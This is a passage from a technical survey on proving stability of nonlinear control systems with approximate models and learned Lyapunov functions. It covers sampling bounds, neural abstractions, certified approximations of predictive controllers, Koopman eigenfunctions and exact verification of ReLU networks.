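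In the published tests, the Lipschitz constants come mostly from the system equations, which the method is supposed to work without. The black-box paper computes its bounds from the derivatives of the benchmark systems, except for the steering controller, where it derives one by hand. The 2022 paper uses the derivatives for the unicycle, and its value for the pendulum, 33.214, is exactly what the pendulum equation gives. Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known from physics. The experiments test whether the methods work when K_f is correct, but not whether an engineer could find a correct K_f for an unknown system.

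Physics sometimes supplies a Lipschitz constant. If we know that a machine is a pendulum at least 0.4 metres long, its gravity term has a Lipschitz constant of at most 9.8/0.4 = 24.5 per second squared. This bound fails if the equation leaves out an effect such as dry friction, which changes abruptly when the direction of motion reverses.

Reporting the largest K_f for which the proof holds is therefore useful. On a regular grid, the Van der Pol certificate holds for any K_f up to 5.4, about twice the true value on the disc.

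### How the number of samples grows with dimension

A regular grid with covering radius h has a spacing of 2h/√n in n dimensions. A cube with sides of length a therefore needs about

(a√n / 2h)ⁿ

samples. Suppose we keep the side length of 3 and the covering radius of 0.00087 from the Van der Pol example. Two dimensions require 6 million samples, three require 27 billion, and four require 140 trillion. Doubling K_f + K_f̂ halves the permitted h and multiplies these numbers by 2ⁿ.

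Rearranging the samples cannot avoid exponential growth in their number, because the balls of radius h around them must have a total volume at least as large as the domain's. The black-box method uses larger balls, but each sample still proves decrease only within a distance of ‖f(y)‖/L, so for a given ratio of speed to L, the number of balls also grows exponentially with the dimension. In the method's tests, one of the three-dimensional systems reached the limit of 500,000 samples even at radius 1, although the last V the method proposed was correct.

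Near the equilibrium, choosing samples where they are needed is clearly better than using a uniform grid. The speed ‖f(y)‖ is at most L‖y‖, so the ball around each sample has to shrink in proportion to the sample's distance from the origin. If f is close to linear there, the ring between distances r and 2r needs about the same number of samples for any r. Halving the radius of the excluded ball then adds only one ring. A uniform grid would have to become twice as fine everywhere, which multiplies the number of samples by 2ⁿ.

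Dividing a large system into agents also helps, because the samples need to cover only one agent and its neighbours at a time. But the next state of a drone in a formation still depends on twelve variables, which are the positions and velocities, in three dimensions, of that drone and the one ahead. A grid with ten values for each variable has a trillion points, and its covering radius on a unit cube is still 0.17.

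## Error bounds from exhaustive computation over the domain

If we have the equations of f, a program can bound f over whole regions, so we no longer need a Lipschitz constant supplied separately. A surrogate f̂ can still be useful if the equations contain roots or exponentials that slow a verifier down, if f is a large neural network, or if f includes a controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. We must then prove that ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε at every x in the domain.

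Even for polynomials, bounding the difference between two rates of change over a domain is a nonconvex optimization problem and NP-hard, as Cardelli, Tribastone and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Error Bounds on Approximate Model Abstractions through Reachability Analysis* (2018). The programs below split the problem into pieces they can settle one at a time, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

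### Neural abstractions

A *neural abstraction* of f is a neural network f̂ together with a proven error bound ε on a domain. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced the idea. They let the true system have a disturbance of its own, of size at most ν, and require

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε − ν for all x in the domain.

The true velocity then differs from f̂(x) by at most (ε − ν) + ν = ε, so the true system is again the surrogate plus a disturbance d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. This bound does not require f to be Lipschitz.

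Training alternates between two programs. The first fits the network to samples of f by gradient descent on the squared error. The second, the SMT solver dReal, searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds ε − ν. If it finds such a state, it and nearby states are added to the samples, and training resumes. If dReal proves no such state exists, the network and its bound form a neural abstraction. The user can fix ε in advance or set it to the largest error on the samples plus an allowance.

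Abate and colleagues used the result to prove safety (that trajectories avoid a forbidden region), not stability. They chose ReLU networks because such a network is linear, up to a constant, wherever the same neurons are active. One of their networks has 22 neurons, which allow about 4 million activation patterns, but only 32 occur in the domain. The nonlinear system becomes 32 linear ones, each valid in its own polygon and subject to the disturbance d. SpaceEx, a program for linear systems, then computed the reachable states. The whole procedure took 59 seconds on a system with unbounded derivatives, which the established program Flow* could not handle. On a smooth jet-engine model, Flow* took 1.3 seconds and the neural abstraction took 215 seconds.

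*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) presents learned abstractions as a way to avoid the drawbacks of conventional ones, which it describes as either slow to compute or very large. But in the experiments of Abate and colleagues, certifying the network took longer than any other step, although no network had more than 28 neurons.

### Certified linear models with refinement

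dReal is slow here because it has to reason about the nonlinear f and the network together. Mathiesen and colleagues separate the two. On a small box around a centre z, they enclose each component of f between two parallel linear functions:

f_j(z) + J_j(z)(x − z) + r_j^min ≤ f_j(x) ≤ f_j(z) + J_j(z)(x − z) + r_j^max.

Here J_j(z) is the row of first derivatives of f_j at z, and r_j^min and r_j^max bound the remainder of the Taylor expansion on the box. If the second derivatives of f_j have norm at most M on the box, the remainder is at most ½M‖x − z‖². The network is accurate to within ε on the box if, at every x in it,

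f_j(z) + J_j(z)(x − z) + r_j^max − f̂_j(x) < ε,
f̂_j(x) − f_j(z) − J_j(z)(x − z) − r_j^min < ε.

The first inequality limits how far f can lie above the network, and the second how far below. Neither contains f at a variable state any more, only a linear function and a network, and verifiers for neural networks can handle that combination. The procedure for each output j is:

1. Take a box and compute the linear model and its remainder.
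2. If r_j^max − r_j^min is greater than ε, cut the box in two and start again, without looking at the network.
3. Otherwise, ask the network verifier Marabou for a state that violates one of the two inequalities. If none exists, the box is certified.
4. If Marabou returns a state, compute the actual error there. An error above ε is a genuine counterexample. If the actual error is smaller, the enclosure was too loose, so cut the box and return to step 1.

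To decide where to cut a box, the program moves a short way from its centre along each axis and compares the linear model with f. It prioritises the axis with the largest discrepancy. Variables that enter f_j only linearly cause no remainder, so they need few cuts or none. The boxes are independent, so the program can process them in parallel.

In the water tank, one of the test systems, the width of the boxes varies across the domain. The water level x follows dx/dt = 1.5 − √x on the domain from 0.1 to 10. The remainder of the linear model at z is exactly (√x − √z)²/(2√z). For ε = 0.007, step 2 allows a box about 2.3 wide at the top of the domain but only 0.10 wide at the bottom, where √x curves most.

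Halving the width of a box reduces the remainder to about a quarter, whereas halving h in the previous section's sampling bound, (K_f + K_f̂)h + α, only halves the first term. If the margin between the true error and ε becomes a quarter as large, then in two dimensions the linear models need about 4 times as many boxes, while the sampling bound needs 16 times as many samples. Both numbers grow exponentially with dimension. If the true error is below ε by any margin and f is smooth, the check always succeeds once the boxes are small enough.

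The enclosure can also work where no Lipschitz constant exists. One test system contains √x on [0, 1], where the slope of √x is infinite at zero. Because √x is concave, its values at the ends of a box are enough to bound the remainder. With ε = 0.03, a box that starts at zero can be up to 0.0072 wide.

### The comparison with dReal

Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method with dReal on ten larger networks, each with three layers of 64 neurons. The table gives the individual times for seven of them. The time limit was one hour.

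| System | Variables | ε | Linear models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.3 s | Timeout |
| Van der Pol | 2 | 0.25 | 48.8 s | Timeout |
| Sine system | 2 | 0.02 | 69.1 s | Timeout |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.5 s | Timeout |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | Not stated | 94.5 s | Timeout |

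The spacecraft's seven variables are five states and two control inputs. The method certified the whole domain in every case. With 12 neurons and a looser ε of 0.097, both programs took 0.02 seconds on the water tank, so the large gap in the first row appears only with the bigger network and tighter bound.

When certification fails on some boxes, as in the trajectory-prediction test, the method still returns a list of the boxes that passed, whereas dReal returns a single counterexample. A stability proof can use this list because failed boxes outside the chosen sublevel set do not affect the proof.

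The same paper tests the method on a much larger problem, in which f is itself a network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on simulated steps of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. They then trained a second network with 128 neurons per layer to imitate the first, reducing the number of parameters from 4.2 million to 67,000. A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so they obtained the linear enclosures by bound propagation instead of Taylor's theorem. Proving ε = 0.6 took 89 hours and 13 minutes and required about 3.5 million boxes.

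An error of up to 0.6, or 1% of the domain's 60-unit width, can occur in every step of 0.02 time units. A stable system that contracts at rate 1 per unit of time shrinks distances by only about 2% per step, so these errors could add up to 50 × 0.6 = 30, half the width of the domain. The bound also covers only the difference from the larger network. The 89 hours of computation did not bound that network's own error relative to the Lorenz equations.

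### From the certified error to a stability proof

Mathiesen and colleagues stop at the error bound and do not prove stability. To continue, we need a candidate V and a sublevel set V ≤ c inside the certified domain. Their bound is in the maximum norm, so the error term uses the dual norm, the 1-norm of the gradient. The verifier must prove

∇V(x)·f̂(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖₁ε < 0

at every state of the sublevel set outside a small core around the equilibrium. This condition no longer contains f. If the core lies inside a smaller sublevel set, trajectories of the true system enter that smaller set and stay there.

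For the water tank, the equilibrium is x = 2.25, where √x = 1.5. With V = (x − 2.25)², the condition requires f̂(x) > ε below the equilibrium and f̂(x) < −ε above it. Since f̂ is within ε of f, the condition holds wherever |1.5 − √x| > 2ε, whatever the network's weights. The factor of 2 arises because the network may understate the true speed by ε, and the proof subtracts another ε in case the network overstates the speed. For ε = 0.007, the condition holds below 2.208 and above 2.292, so the level settles between these values. For the small network, with ε = 0.097, the level settles between 1.71 and 2.87.

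The proof does not yet cover all starting levels up to 10. V is symmetric about 2.25 and the domain starts at 0.1, so the largest sublevel set that fits reaches only 4.4. Dividing V by 2.15² below the equilibrium and by 7.75² above it gives another continuously differentiable function, whose sublevel sets can fill almost the whole domain.

The constant ε gives only practical stability, but f is known here, so we can use it directly in the core. The function 1.5 − √x has slope −1/3 at the equilibrium, and it is positive below 2.25 and negative above it. Together with the argument from ε, this proves that the level converges to 2.25.

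The same steps would not work for every system in the table. For the nonlinear oscillator, ε = 0.165 confines the state to within 0.42 of the origin on a domain from −3 to 3. The form of the Van der Pol oscillator used for the test has an unstable equilibrium at the origin. The sine system's trajectories near the origin are closed curves, so it is stable but not asymptotically stable, and no positive ε is small enough.

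For the water tank, we could have checked V against f directly, without the surrogate. The surrogate makes more sense when f takes a lot of computation to analyse and engineers want to try many candidates for V, since they certify f̂ only once. We can also use the linear enclosures directly in the final inequality. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) does this for barrier functions, which are used to prove that a system stays within a safe set. This removes ε from the proof, but each new candidate requires another pass over the nonlinear terms.

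### A neural network in place of model predictive control

The repeated optimization in model predictive control (MPC) can take too long on a cheap processor. A network trained to imitate the MPC controller is much faster, but the stability proof applies to the original. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the largest difference between the two,

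ε_u = max over x of ‖k_MPC(x) − k_NN(x)‖∞,

for a linear system x+ = Ax + Bu with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. They use a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1.

The encoding is exact. Suppose a neuron computes a = max(0, z), and we know that z lies between l < 0 and m > 0. The constraints

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ z − l(1 − β),  a ≤ mβ,  β = 0 or 1

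force a = z if β = 1 and a = 0 if β = 0. The MPC controller needs one such switch for each inequality constraint in its optimization problem. At the optimal plan, either the constraint has no slack or its multiplier is zero. (The multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost would fall if we loosened the constraint.) The conditions "multiplier ≤ Mβ" and "slack ≤ M(1 − β)" express this choice, where M is a number larger than either quantity can be. If M is too small, the program may miss the worst state, and Schwan and colleagues warn that a value that is too large can cause numerical trouble.

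The solver then maximizes the difference over all states and switches together. It splits on the switches instead of on boxes of states, and it discards a group of switch combinations once a bound shows that none can exceed the largest difference found so far. If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid upper bound on ε_u.

The method requires piecewise linear activations. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) extends such tools to smooth activations by replacing each one with linear pieces plus a bounded error. It distributes a fixed number of pieces among the neurons to minimize the total error bound. In a stability proof, that bound would have to be added to ε_u.

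### The stability condition and a power converter

To use ε_u, Schwan and colleagues start from *tube MPC*, a form of MPC that tolerates input disturbances up to a chosen size w̄. It plans with tightened constraints, and a linear feedback K keeps the real state within a fixed set E around the plan. The set E is invariant, meaning that a state in E stays in E under the controller u = Kx as long as the disturbance is at most w̄.

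A network that imitates this controller acts like the controller itself plus a disturbance of size at most ε_u. The stability condition is therefore

ε_u ≤ w̄.

If the error bound holds on the region where the tube MPC problem has a solution, the network satisfies the constraints and the state converges to E, which is practical stability. To obtain asymptotic stability, the controller switches from the network to u = Kx once the state is in E. The published proof assumes that the state enters E, although a trajectory can approach a set forever without entering it. If ε_u is strictly less than w̄, the state does enter E, because close to E the tube controller acts like u = Kx and the smaller disturbance drives the state towards a scaled-down copy of E inside the original.

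The paper's example is a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The states are a current and a voltage, and the input is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a switch is on. The tube controller tolerates w̄ = 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples, had ε_u = 0.073, which is below w̄, so the condition holds.

For an ordinary MPC controller without a tube, the network's largest difference from the controller was 0.24, about a quarter of the input's range, at zero current and close to the voltage limit. There was no tolerance w̄ to compare this with, so Schwan and colleagues checked the Lyapunov inequality directly, using the optimal MPC cost as V. This check, a mixed-integer problem with a quadratic objective, succeeded, so the network is stabilizing despite its larger error. But they could compute only an outer estimate and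 a very conservative inner estimate of the region of attraction, whereas the tube certificate covers the whole feasible region.

A second test shows that a controller can be stable even when its error is too large for an earlier criterion, by Fabiani and Goulart. Schwan and colleagues applied that criterion to a double integrator (a mass pushed by a force). It proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the origin if ε_u < 0.167. To prove exponential stability, it needs ε_u < 0.001 and a proportional error bound, namely a Lipschitz constant below 0.044 for the error near the origin. Large enough networks met the 0.167 limit, but none met the other two, and the error's Lipschitz constant was usually too high by orders of magnitude. The direct check proved asymptotic stability for nearly all of the networks, including small ones that failed even the 0.167 limit.

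The computation time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and rises with the length of the planning horizon, because each neuron and each inequality adds a switch. It does not depend directly on the number of states. For larger networks, finding the worst error took longer than checking stability directly. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses mixed-integer programs to check a learned V and a learned controller together on models of a pendulum and quadrotors, and names scalability as its biggest challenge.

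### Nonlinear predictive control

If the model is nonlinear, the optimal input is generally no longer a piecewise linear function of the state, and an exact MILP is not available. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, keep the idea of a robust controller that tolerates the network's error but return to samples and Lipschitz constants to bound that error. Their example is a chemical reactor with four concentrations as states. They allow ε_u = 0.05, a tenth of the input's range, of which 0.01 is for errors at the samples. With Lipschitz constants of 3.15 for the MPC controller and 3.5 for the network, the covering radius must be at most

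h = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5) = 0.0060.

This took 6.4 million samples, about what a regular grid with that covering radius needs on the feasible region. The network's constant is a proven bound, because training enforces it. The controller's constant is an estimate from finite differences at 10,000 points, so it could be too low. But the largest error at the samples was only 0.0014, and with that value the bound still holds for any controller constant up to about 4.6. The theorem also requires each state to have a nearby sample in the same smooth region of the control law, which a dense grid does not guarantee.

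In 16,000 evaluations on simulated trajectories, the network's error never exceeded 0.0009, less than a fiftieth of the certified bound. The controller must still tighten its constraints to tolerate the full bound. In a second example by Alsmeier and colleagues, a drone that moves vertically, allowing for a thrust error of 3 newtons reduces the usable range of altitudes by about 31% and of speeds by 37% at the end of a 30-step plan.

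Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, measure the network's error by its cost instead. Let V be the optimal MPC cost, and let the equilibrium be the origin. Suppose the network's plan is feasible and costs at most η‖x‖² + β more than the optimal one, and each step costs at least q‖x‖² with q > η. If V is at most b‖x‖², then

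V(x+) ≤ ρV(x) + β, with ρ = 1 − (q − η)/b.

V therefore settles at or below β/(1 − ρ), provided the level of the starting sublevel set is at least that value. The term η‖x‖² vanishes at the equilibrium and only slows convergence, while β acts like a constant error. If β = 0, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

To bound the extra cost, the program relaxes the nonlinear dynamics to a convex problem, whose minimum cannot exceed the true optimal cost. It subdivides the domain wherever the resulting bound is too loose. In a test with two connected tanks, the bound on β reached zero over much of the region but stayed positive near the equilibrium. The lower bound on the optimal cost is computed exhaustively, but the upper bound on the cost of the network's plan comes from 165 samples per region and holds only with high probability. Wang and colleagues state that this does not by itself prove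 stability. The theorem also requires a feasible plan at every state. The network's own plans were feasible at 39% of 6,372 test states, and a correction procedure made them feasible at all but five.

### The written model and the physical plant

In all of these methods, f is a set of equations or another program. If the physical plant follows a different law p, the triangle inequality gives

‖p(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖p(x) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖.

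Exhaustive computation bounds only the second term. The converter certificate, for example, applies to a linearized model in discrete time. Schwan and colleagues ran a network controller on a real converter, where it satisfied the limits and settled in 2.33 milliseconds, but they tested the controller without a tube. Engineers usually reserve the tube's tolerance for distortion caused by the converter's switching. The network uses 0.073 of the 0.1 available, leaving 0.027 for that distortion and every other difference between the circuit and its model. If the distortion alone could reach 0.1, the tube would have to tolerate at least 0.173, and the engineers would have to redesign the controller, retrain the network and repeat the computation.

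The definition by Abate and colleagues includes the first term, the disturbance bound ν, but the user has to supply its value. For a physical plant, this requires measurements and an assumption about what happens between them, which raises the same difficulties as the sampling methods.

Once ν is larger than the network's error, further computation gains little. Suppose the real water tank's rate of change can differ from 1.5 − √x by up to ν = 0.05. If the network's error is certified to be at most 0.007, the total bound is 0.057, and the level settles between 2.06 and 2.45. A network with no error would narrow this range only to between 2.10 and 2.40.

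## Approximate Lyapunov functions checked against exact dynamics

If we know the equations for f and can bound f on small regions, we can check the Lyapunov inequality using f itself. The Lyapunov function V̂ is then the only approximate part of the proof. We don't need to bound its error, because any V̂ that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions proves stability, even if it is far from the function it was meant to approximate.

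Conversely, a V̂ close to a valid Lyapunov function can fail. For dx/dt = −x, the function V = x² is valid, and V̂ = x² + 0.001 sin²(100x) is always within 0.001 of it. But the slope of V̂ is 2x + 0.1 sin(200x), which is negative at x = 0.0236, so V̂ rises there as the state moves towards the origin. The check must therefore cover the gradient of V̂ as well as its values.

### The Lyapunov equation and its residual

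Many methods look for a particular V by prescribing its rate of decrease. They choose a function ω that is positive away from the origin and try to solve the Lyapunov partial differential equation

∇V(x)·f(x) = −ω(x), with V(0) = 0.

On an invariant region from which all trajectories converge to the origin, the solution is the integral of ω along the future trajectory, as in Massera's construction. An approximate solution V̂ leaves a *residual*

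r(x) = ∇V̂(x)·f(x) + ω(x).

Training a network usually makes r small at sampled states. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* proves what follows if r is small at every state. Suppose that r(x) ≤ εω(x) for some ε < 1. Then

∇V̂·f = −ω + r ≤ −(1 − ε)ω,

so V̂ decreases. Integrating along a trajectory that converges to the origin gives

V̂(x) = ∫₀^∞ (ω − r) dt ≥ (1 − ε)V(x),

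so V̂ is also positive. The one-sided bound therefore makes V̂ a Lyapunov function. If r ≥ −εω holds as well, the same integral limits the distance from the true solution:

|V̂(x) − V(x)| ≤ εV(x) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε))V̂(x).

The last expression contains only V̂, so we can compute it without knowing V.

In the scalar system dx/dt = −x + x³, for example, every state with |x| < 1 converges to zero. With ω = 2x², the exact solution is V = −ln(1 − x²). The approximation V̂ = x² has a residual of 2x⁴, or x² times ω.

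- On |x| ≤ 0.5, the two-sided bound holds with ε = 0.25. At x = 0.5 the true error is 13%, since V̂ = 0.25 and V = 0.288.
- On |x| ≤ 0.9, it holds with ε = 0.81. At x = 0.9, V̂ is about half of V.
- As |x| approaches 1, V̂ approaches 1 and V grows without limit. V̂ still decreases on the whole region of attraction.

The function 10x² also passes the one-sided test on any closed interval inside |x| < 1. It fails the two-sided test because it decreases much faster than ω prescribes.

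These results assume that trajectories converge, which a small residual alone does not prove. For example, V̂ = −x²/2 solves the equation exactly for the unstable system dx/dt = x with ω = x². We can avoid the assumption by using a sublevel set of V̂ that does not touch the boundary of the checked domain. The argument with this set requires only that V̂ be bounded below on it. It shows that trajectories starting in the set converge to the origin, and therefore that V̂ is positive at every other state in the set.

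The residual bound has to be relative to ω. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* gives a counterexample for a constant bound, with dx/dt = −x and r = δ ln 2/|ln |x||. For |x| < 0.5, this residual is at most δ, and it vanishes at the origin. But along a trajectory it decays only like 1/t, so its integral is infinite for every δ > 0.

A relative bound is hard to verify near the origin, where r and ω both vanish. The paper first subtracts the constant and linear terms of V̂ at the origin, which makes r and its gradient zero there. If ω(x) ≥ α‖x‖² in a small ball, the relative bound holds there whenever the Hessian of r has norm at most 2εα throughout the ball, because Taylor's theorem then gives |r| ≤ εα‖x‖² ≤ εω. This condition is easier to verify because 2εα does not shrink near the origin.

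For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, α,β-CROWN took 23 seconds to verify ε = 0.0016 for a network with 100 hidden neurons, and 487 seconds to verify ε = 0.000018 for one with 800. Both runs covered the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Some trajectories leave this square, so the conclusions hold on sublevel sets of V̂ inside it.

Any ε below 1 would have been enough to prove stability. The extra accuracy is useful when V itself measures something, such as the cost of controlling the system. The paper proves a similar theorem for the equation of optimal control, showing that a controller derived from V̂ costs at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε) more than the optimum. In its example, the certified ε of 0.00022 limits the excess cost to 0.044%.

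### Radial basis functions and triangulations

A radial basis function depends only on the distance from a chosen centre. Giesl, Hafstein and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions*, describe a method that combines such functions and their derivatives so that V̂ satisfies the Lyapunov equation exactly at a finite set of points. Between the points there is an error. If h is the covering radius of the set, the Lie derivatives of V̂ and V differ by at most Ch^θ, where θ is larger for smoother problems. With ω = ‖x‖², this gives

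∇V̂·f ≤ −‖x‖² + Ch^θ.

The bound proves that more points eventually help, but C depends on the unknown solution, so we cannot use it to calculate how many points are enough. The bound also fails near the origin, like any constant error bound. The fitted function therefore needs a separate check.

To check an approximate Lyapunov function V̂ against the exact dynamics f, we can divide the domain into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and interpolate linearly between the values of V̂ at the vertices. The interpolated function has a constant gradient g on each simplex. According to Giesl and colleagues, an early version of this method required g·f to be negative only at the vertices, so the function could still increase along trajectories inside a simplex. Later versions add an error term at each vertex that rules this out.

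To derive the term, let the simplex have vertices x₀, …, x_n. Any state in it is a weighted average x = Σλᵢxᵢ, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Let B bound the norm of the matrix of second derivatives of every component f_j on the simplex. Taylor's theorem at x₀ gives

f_j(x) = f_j(x₀) + ∇f_j(x₀)·(x − x₀) + R_j(x), with |R_j(x)| ≤ ½B‖x − x₀‖².

Linear interpolation reproduces the first two terms exactly, so only the remainders contribute to the interpolation error:

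f_j(x) − Σλᵢf_j(xᵢ) = R_j(x) − ΣλᵢR_j(xᵢ).

Let D be the largest distance from x₀ to another vertex. The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is at most D and also at most Σλᵢ‖xᵢ − x₀‖, so its square is at most the product of these two bounds. The interpolation error is therefore at most ΣλᵢEᵢ, with

Eᵢ = ½B‖xᵢ − x₀‖(‖xᵢ − x₀‖ + D).

Taking the inner product with g gives

g·f(x) ≤ Σλᵢ(g·f(xᵢ) + ‖g‖₁Eᵢ).

Now suppose that for some b > 0 every vertex satisfies

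g·f(xᵢ) + ‖g‖₁Eᵢ ≤ −b‖xᵢ‖.

Then g·f(x) ≤ −bΣλᵢ‖xᵢ‖ ≤ −b‖x‖ throughout the simplex. So finitely many inequalities, n + 1 for each simplex, prove the decrease at every state. Giesl and colleagues use a version of Eᵢ with a separate bound for each second derivative.

The new condition is the perturbation inequality with the interpolation error of f as the model error. For a pendulum whose gravity term is sin θ, B is at most 1. If D = 0.1, then Eᵢ is at most 0.01. Halving D divides this bound by four, as with the certified linear models.

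The term E₀ is always zero. In simplices that touch the origin, we choose x₀ = 0, so the condition at that vertex becomes 0 ≤ 0. *Local Dissipativity Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses similar bounds for storage functions, which extend Lyapunov functions to systems with inputs and outputs. It derives a tighter error term but notes that the bounds behave differently at the origin. Shrinking the simplices at the origin is not always enough. A linear f behaves the same at every scale, so if the condition fails for it, we need narrower simplices.

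If the vertex values also satisfy V̂(xᵢ) ≥ a‖xᵢ‖ for some a > 0, the origin is exponentially stable. Every closed sublevel set of V̂ in the interior of the domain then lies in the region of attraction. All these conditions can be written as linear constraints on the vertex values, so a linear program can search for V̂ directly. If the values come from a radial-basis fit instead, the program only has to check that they satisfy the constraints.

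### Truncated Koopman eigenfunctions

Another way to construct V uses *Koopman eigenfunctions*, functions ψ that satisfy

∇ψ(x)·f(x) = λψ(x)

for some number λ. Along a trajectory, ψ changes exactly like e^(λt), even if f is nonlinear. Suppose the linearization at the origin has eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n with negative real parts, and each has an eigenfunction ψᵢ. Let μ be the slowest decay rate, the smallest |Re λᵢ|. Then V = Σ|ψᵢ|² satisfies

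∇V·f = 2ΣRe(λᵢ)|ψᵢ|² ≤ −2μV.

The eigenfunctions are hard to find. *Data-to-Certificates (D2C)* (2026) points out that smooth ones may not exist on the whole state space, for example when a system has several attractors, and that small perturbations can break the exact equality they must satisfy. The Lyapunov inequality is less sensitive to such perturbations. Giesl and colleagues write each eigenfunction as a known linear part plus a nonlinear part, fit the nonlinear part by collocation, and use a triangulation for certification. Their error bound again contains the norm of an unknown function.

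*Error bounds on analytic Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* instead cuts off the Taylor series of each ψᵢ at order N. It assumes that f is analytic and that the eigenvalues are non-resonant, meaning that none is a sum of two or more of the eigenvalues, counting repeats. The eigenfunctions then have convergent Taylor series near the origin. Let Ṽ be the truncated version of V. Suppose that on a region D the truncation changes V by less than ε₁ and its Lie derivative by less than ε₂. Then

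∇Ṽ·f ≤ −2μV + ε₂ ≤ −2μṼ + 2με₁ + ε₂,

which is negative wherever Ṽ exceeds γ₁ = ε₁ + ε₂/(2μ). Let γ₂ be the largest level whose sublevel set fits in D. If γ₁ < γ₂, trajectories that start between the two levels reach the core where Ṽ ≤ γ₁.

The paper concludes that these trajectories start in the region of attraction, but the inequality only proves that they enter the core. The exact V can complete the proof. V is at least γ₂ − ε₁ at the edge of the set Ṽ ≤ γ₂. A trajectory that starts in the connected piece of Ṽ < γ₂ − 2ε₁ around the origin has V below γ₂ − ε₁, so it cannot leave the set Ṽ ≤ γ₂, and V falls exponentially to zero. All these trajectories therefore converge to the origin. This argument does not need ε₂.

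To bound the truncation error, suppose that the series converges for |xᵢ| < S, that |ψ| ≤ M there, and that D is the smaller box |xᵢ| < R. Then the error is at most

(M/(1 − R/S))·(R/S)^(N+1).

The paper's first example is dx/dt = −x + 2x², whose eigenfunction is x/(1 − 2x). With N = 70, R = 0.39, S = 0.45 and M = 5, the error bound is 0.0015. A second bound, based on the size of the omitted coefficients, is 0.00000012. The true error is at most 0.00000005.

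The series' radius of convergence and the asymmetry of V therefore limit the region here, rather than truncation error. The series converges only for |x| < 0.5 because of the unstable equilibrium at 0.5, although every state to the left of that equilibrium converges to the origin. V also rises much faster on the right than on the left, so the largest sublevel set in D extends only from −0.39 to 0.15. In one dimension we can treat the two sides separately, which extends the region to 0.39 on the right. Increasing N changes neither limit. The paper suggests expanding around other states or using other basis functions.

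In both of its examples, the paper estimates S and M from finitely many Taylor coefficients, up to order 200 for a Van der Pol oscillator. Later coefficients could be larger, so these estimates are not proofs. But f and Ṽ are both known, so a verifier can check ∇Ṽ·f < 0 directly, and the proof then doesn't depend on S or M.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, like a function on a triangulation, but training decides where the pieces meet. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use this structure to check a network V against the exact smooth dynamics:

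1. The program starts in one region where V is affine, crosses each of its faces to find the neighbouring regions, and continues until it has listed them all. For a deep network, each further layer subdivides the regions of the layer before, and different processors can work on different regions.
2. It evaluates V at the vertices of every region. An affine function takes its minimum at a vertex, so V is positive throughout if it is positive at every vertex except the origin.
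3. In each region it takes the constant gradient g and tries to prove g·f(x) < 0. It encloses f between linear functions on a box around the region, uses a linear program to discard the parts of the box outside the region, and cuts the box in two if the bound is still too loose.

Because g is constant, the program only has to bound f, not f combined with a nonlinear V. It can subdivide a region until the bound is tight enough, so the fixed error term of the triangulation method disappears.

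The origin must be a vertex, because an affine function cannot have a strict minimum inside a region. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting the first-layer biases to zero. Training and verification alternate, and the verifier returns counterexamples from every region that fails. In one early round for the Lorenz system, with parameters that make the system stable, the verifier found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

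The following table compares the times to verify finished Lyapunov functions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, another neural-network verifier, had access to a graphics processor and checked the whole domain at once. The time limit was one hour.

| System | States | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system | 2 | 3.1 s | 9.8 s | 5.6 s |
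| Lorenz | 3 | 11.7 s | 32.7 s | 8.4 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 143.2 s | Timeout | Timeout |
| Epidemic on a network | 6 | 3.4 s | 21.8 s | Timeout |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | About 3 s | Timeout | Timeout |

The polynomial system has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a sum-of-squares search could not have proved it globally stable. Training and verification time depends more on the number of regions than on the number of states. In the full training runs, the function for the ten-state epidemic had 107 regions and took 77 seconds to train and verify. The one for the robot arm, which has a neural controller, had 3,010 regions and took 53 minutes.

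Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete. A single state is enough to refute a candidate V, but no known algorithm can efficiently prove in every case that none exists. This applies to both positivity and decrease, and checking decrease is already hard when f is quadratic. Checking decrease may be harder still when f contains sines or exponentials, because a counterexample need not have a short exact description that a program can check. Checking positivity is easy if the vertices of all regions are known, so the hard part is finding the regions.

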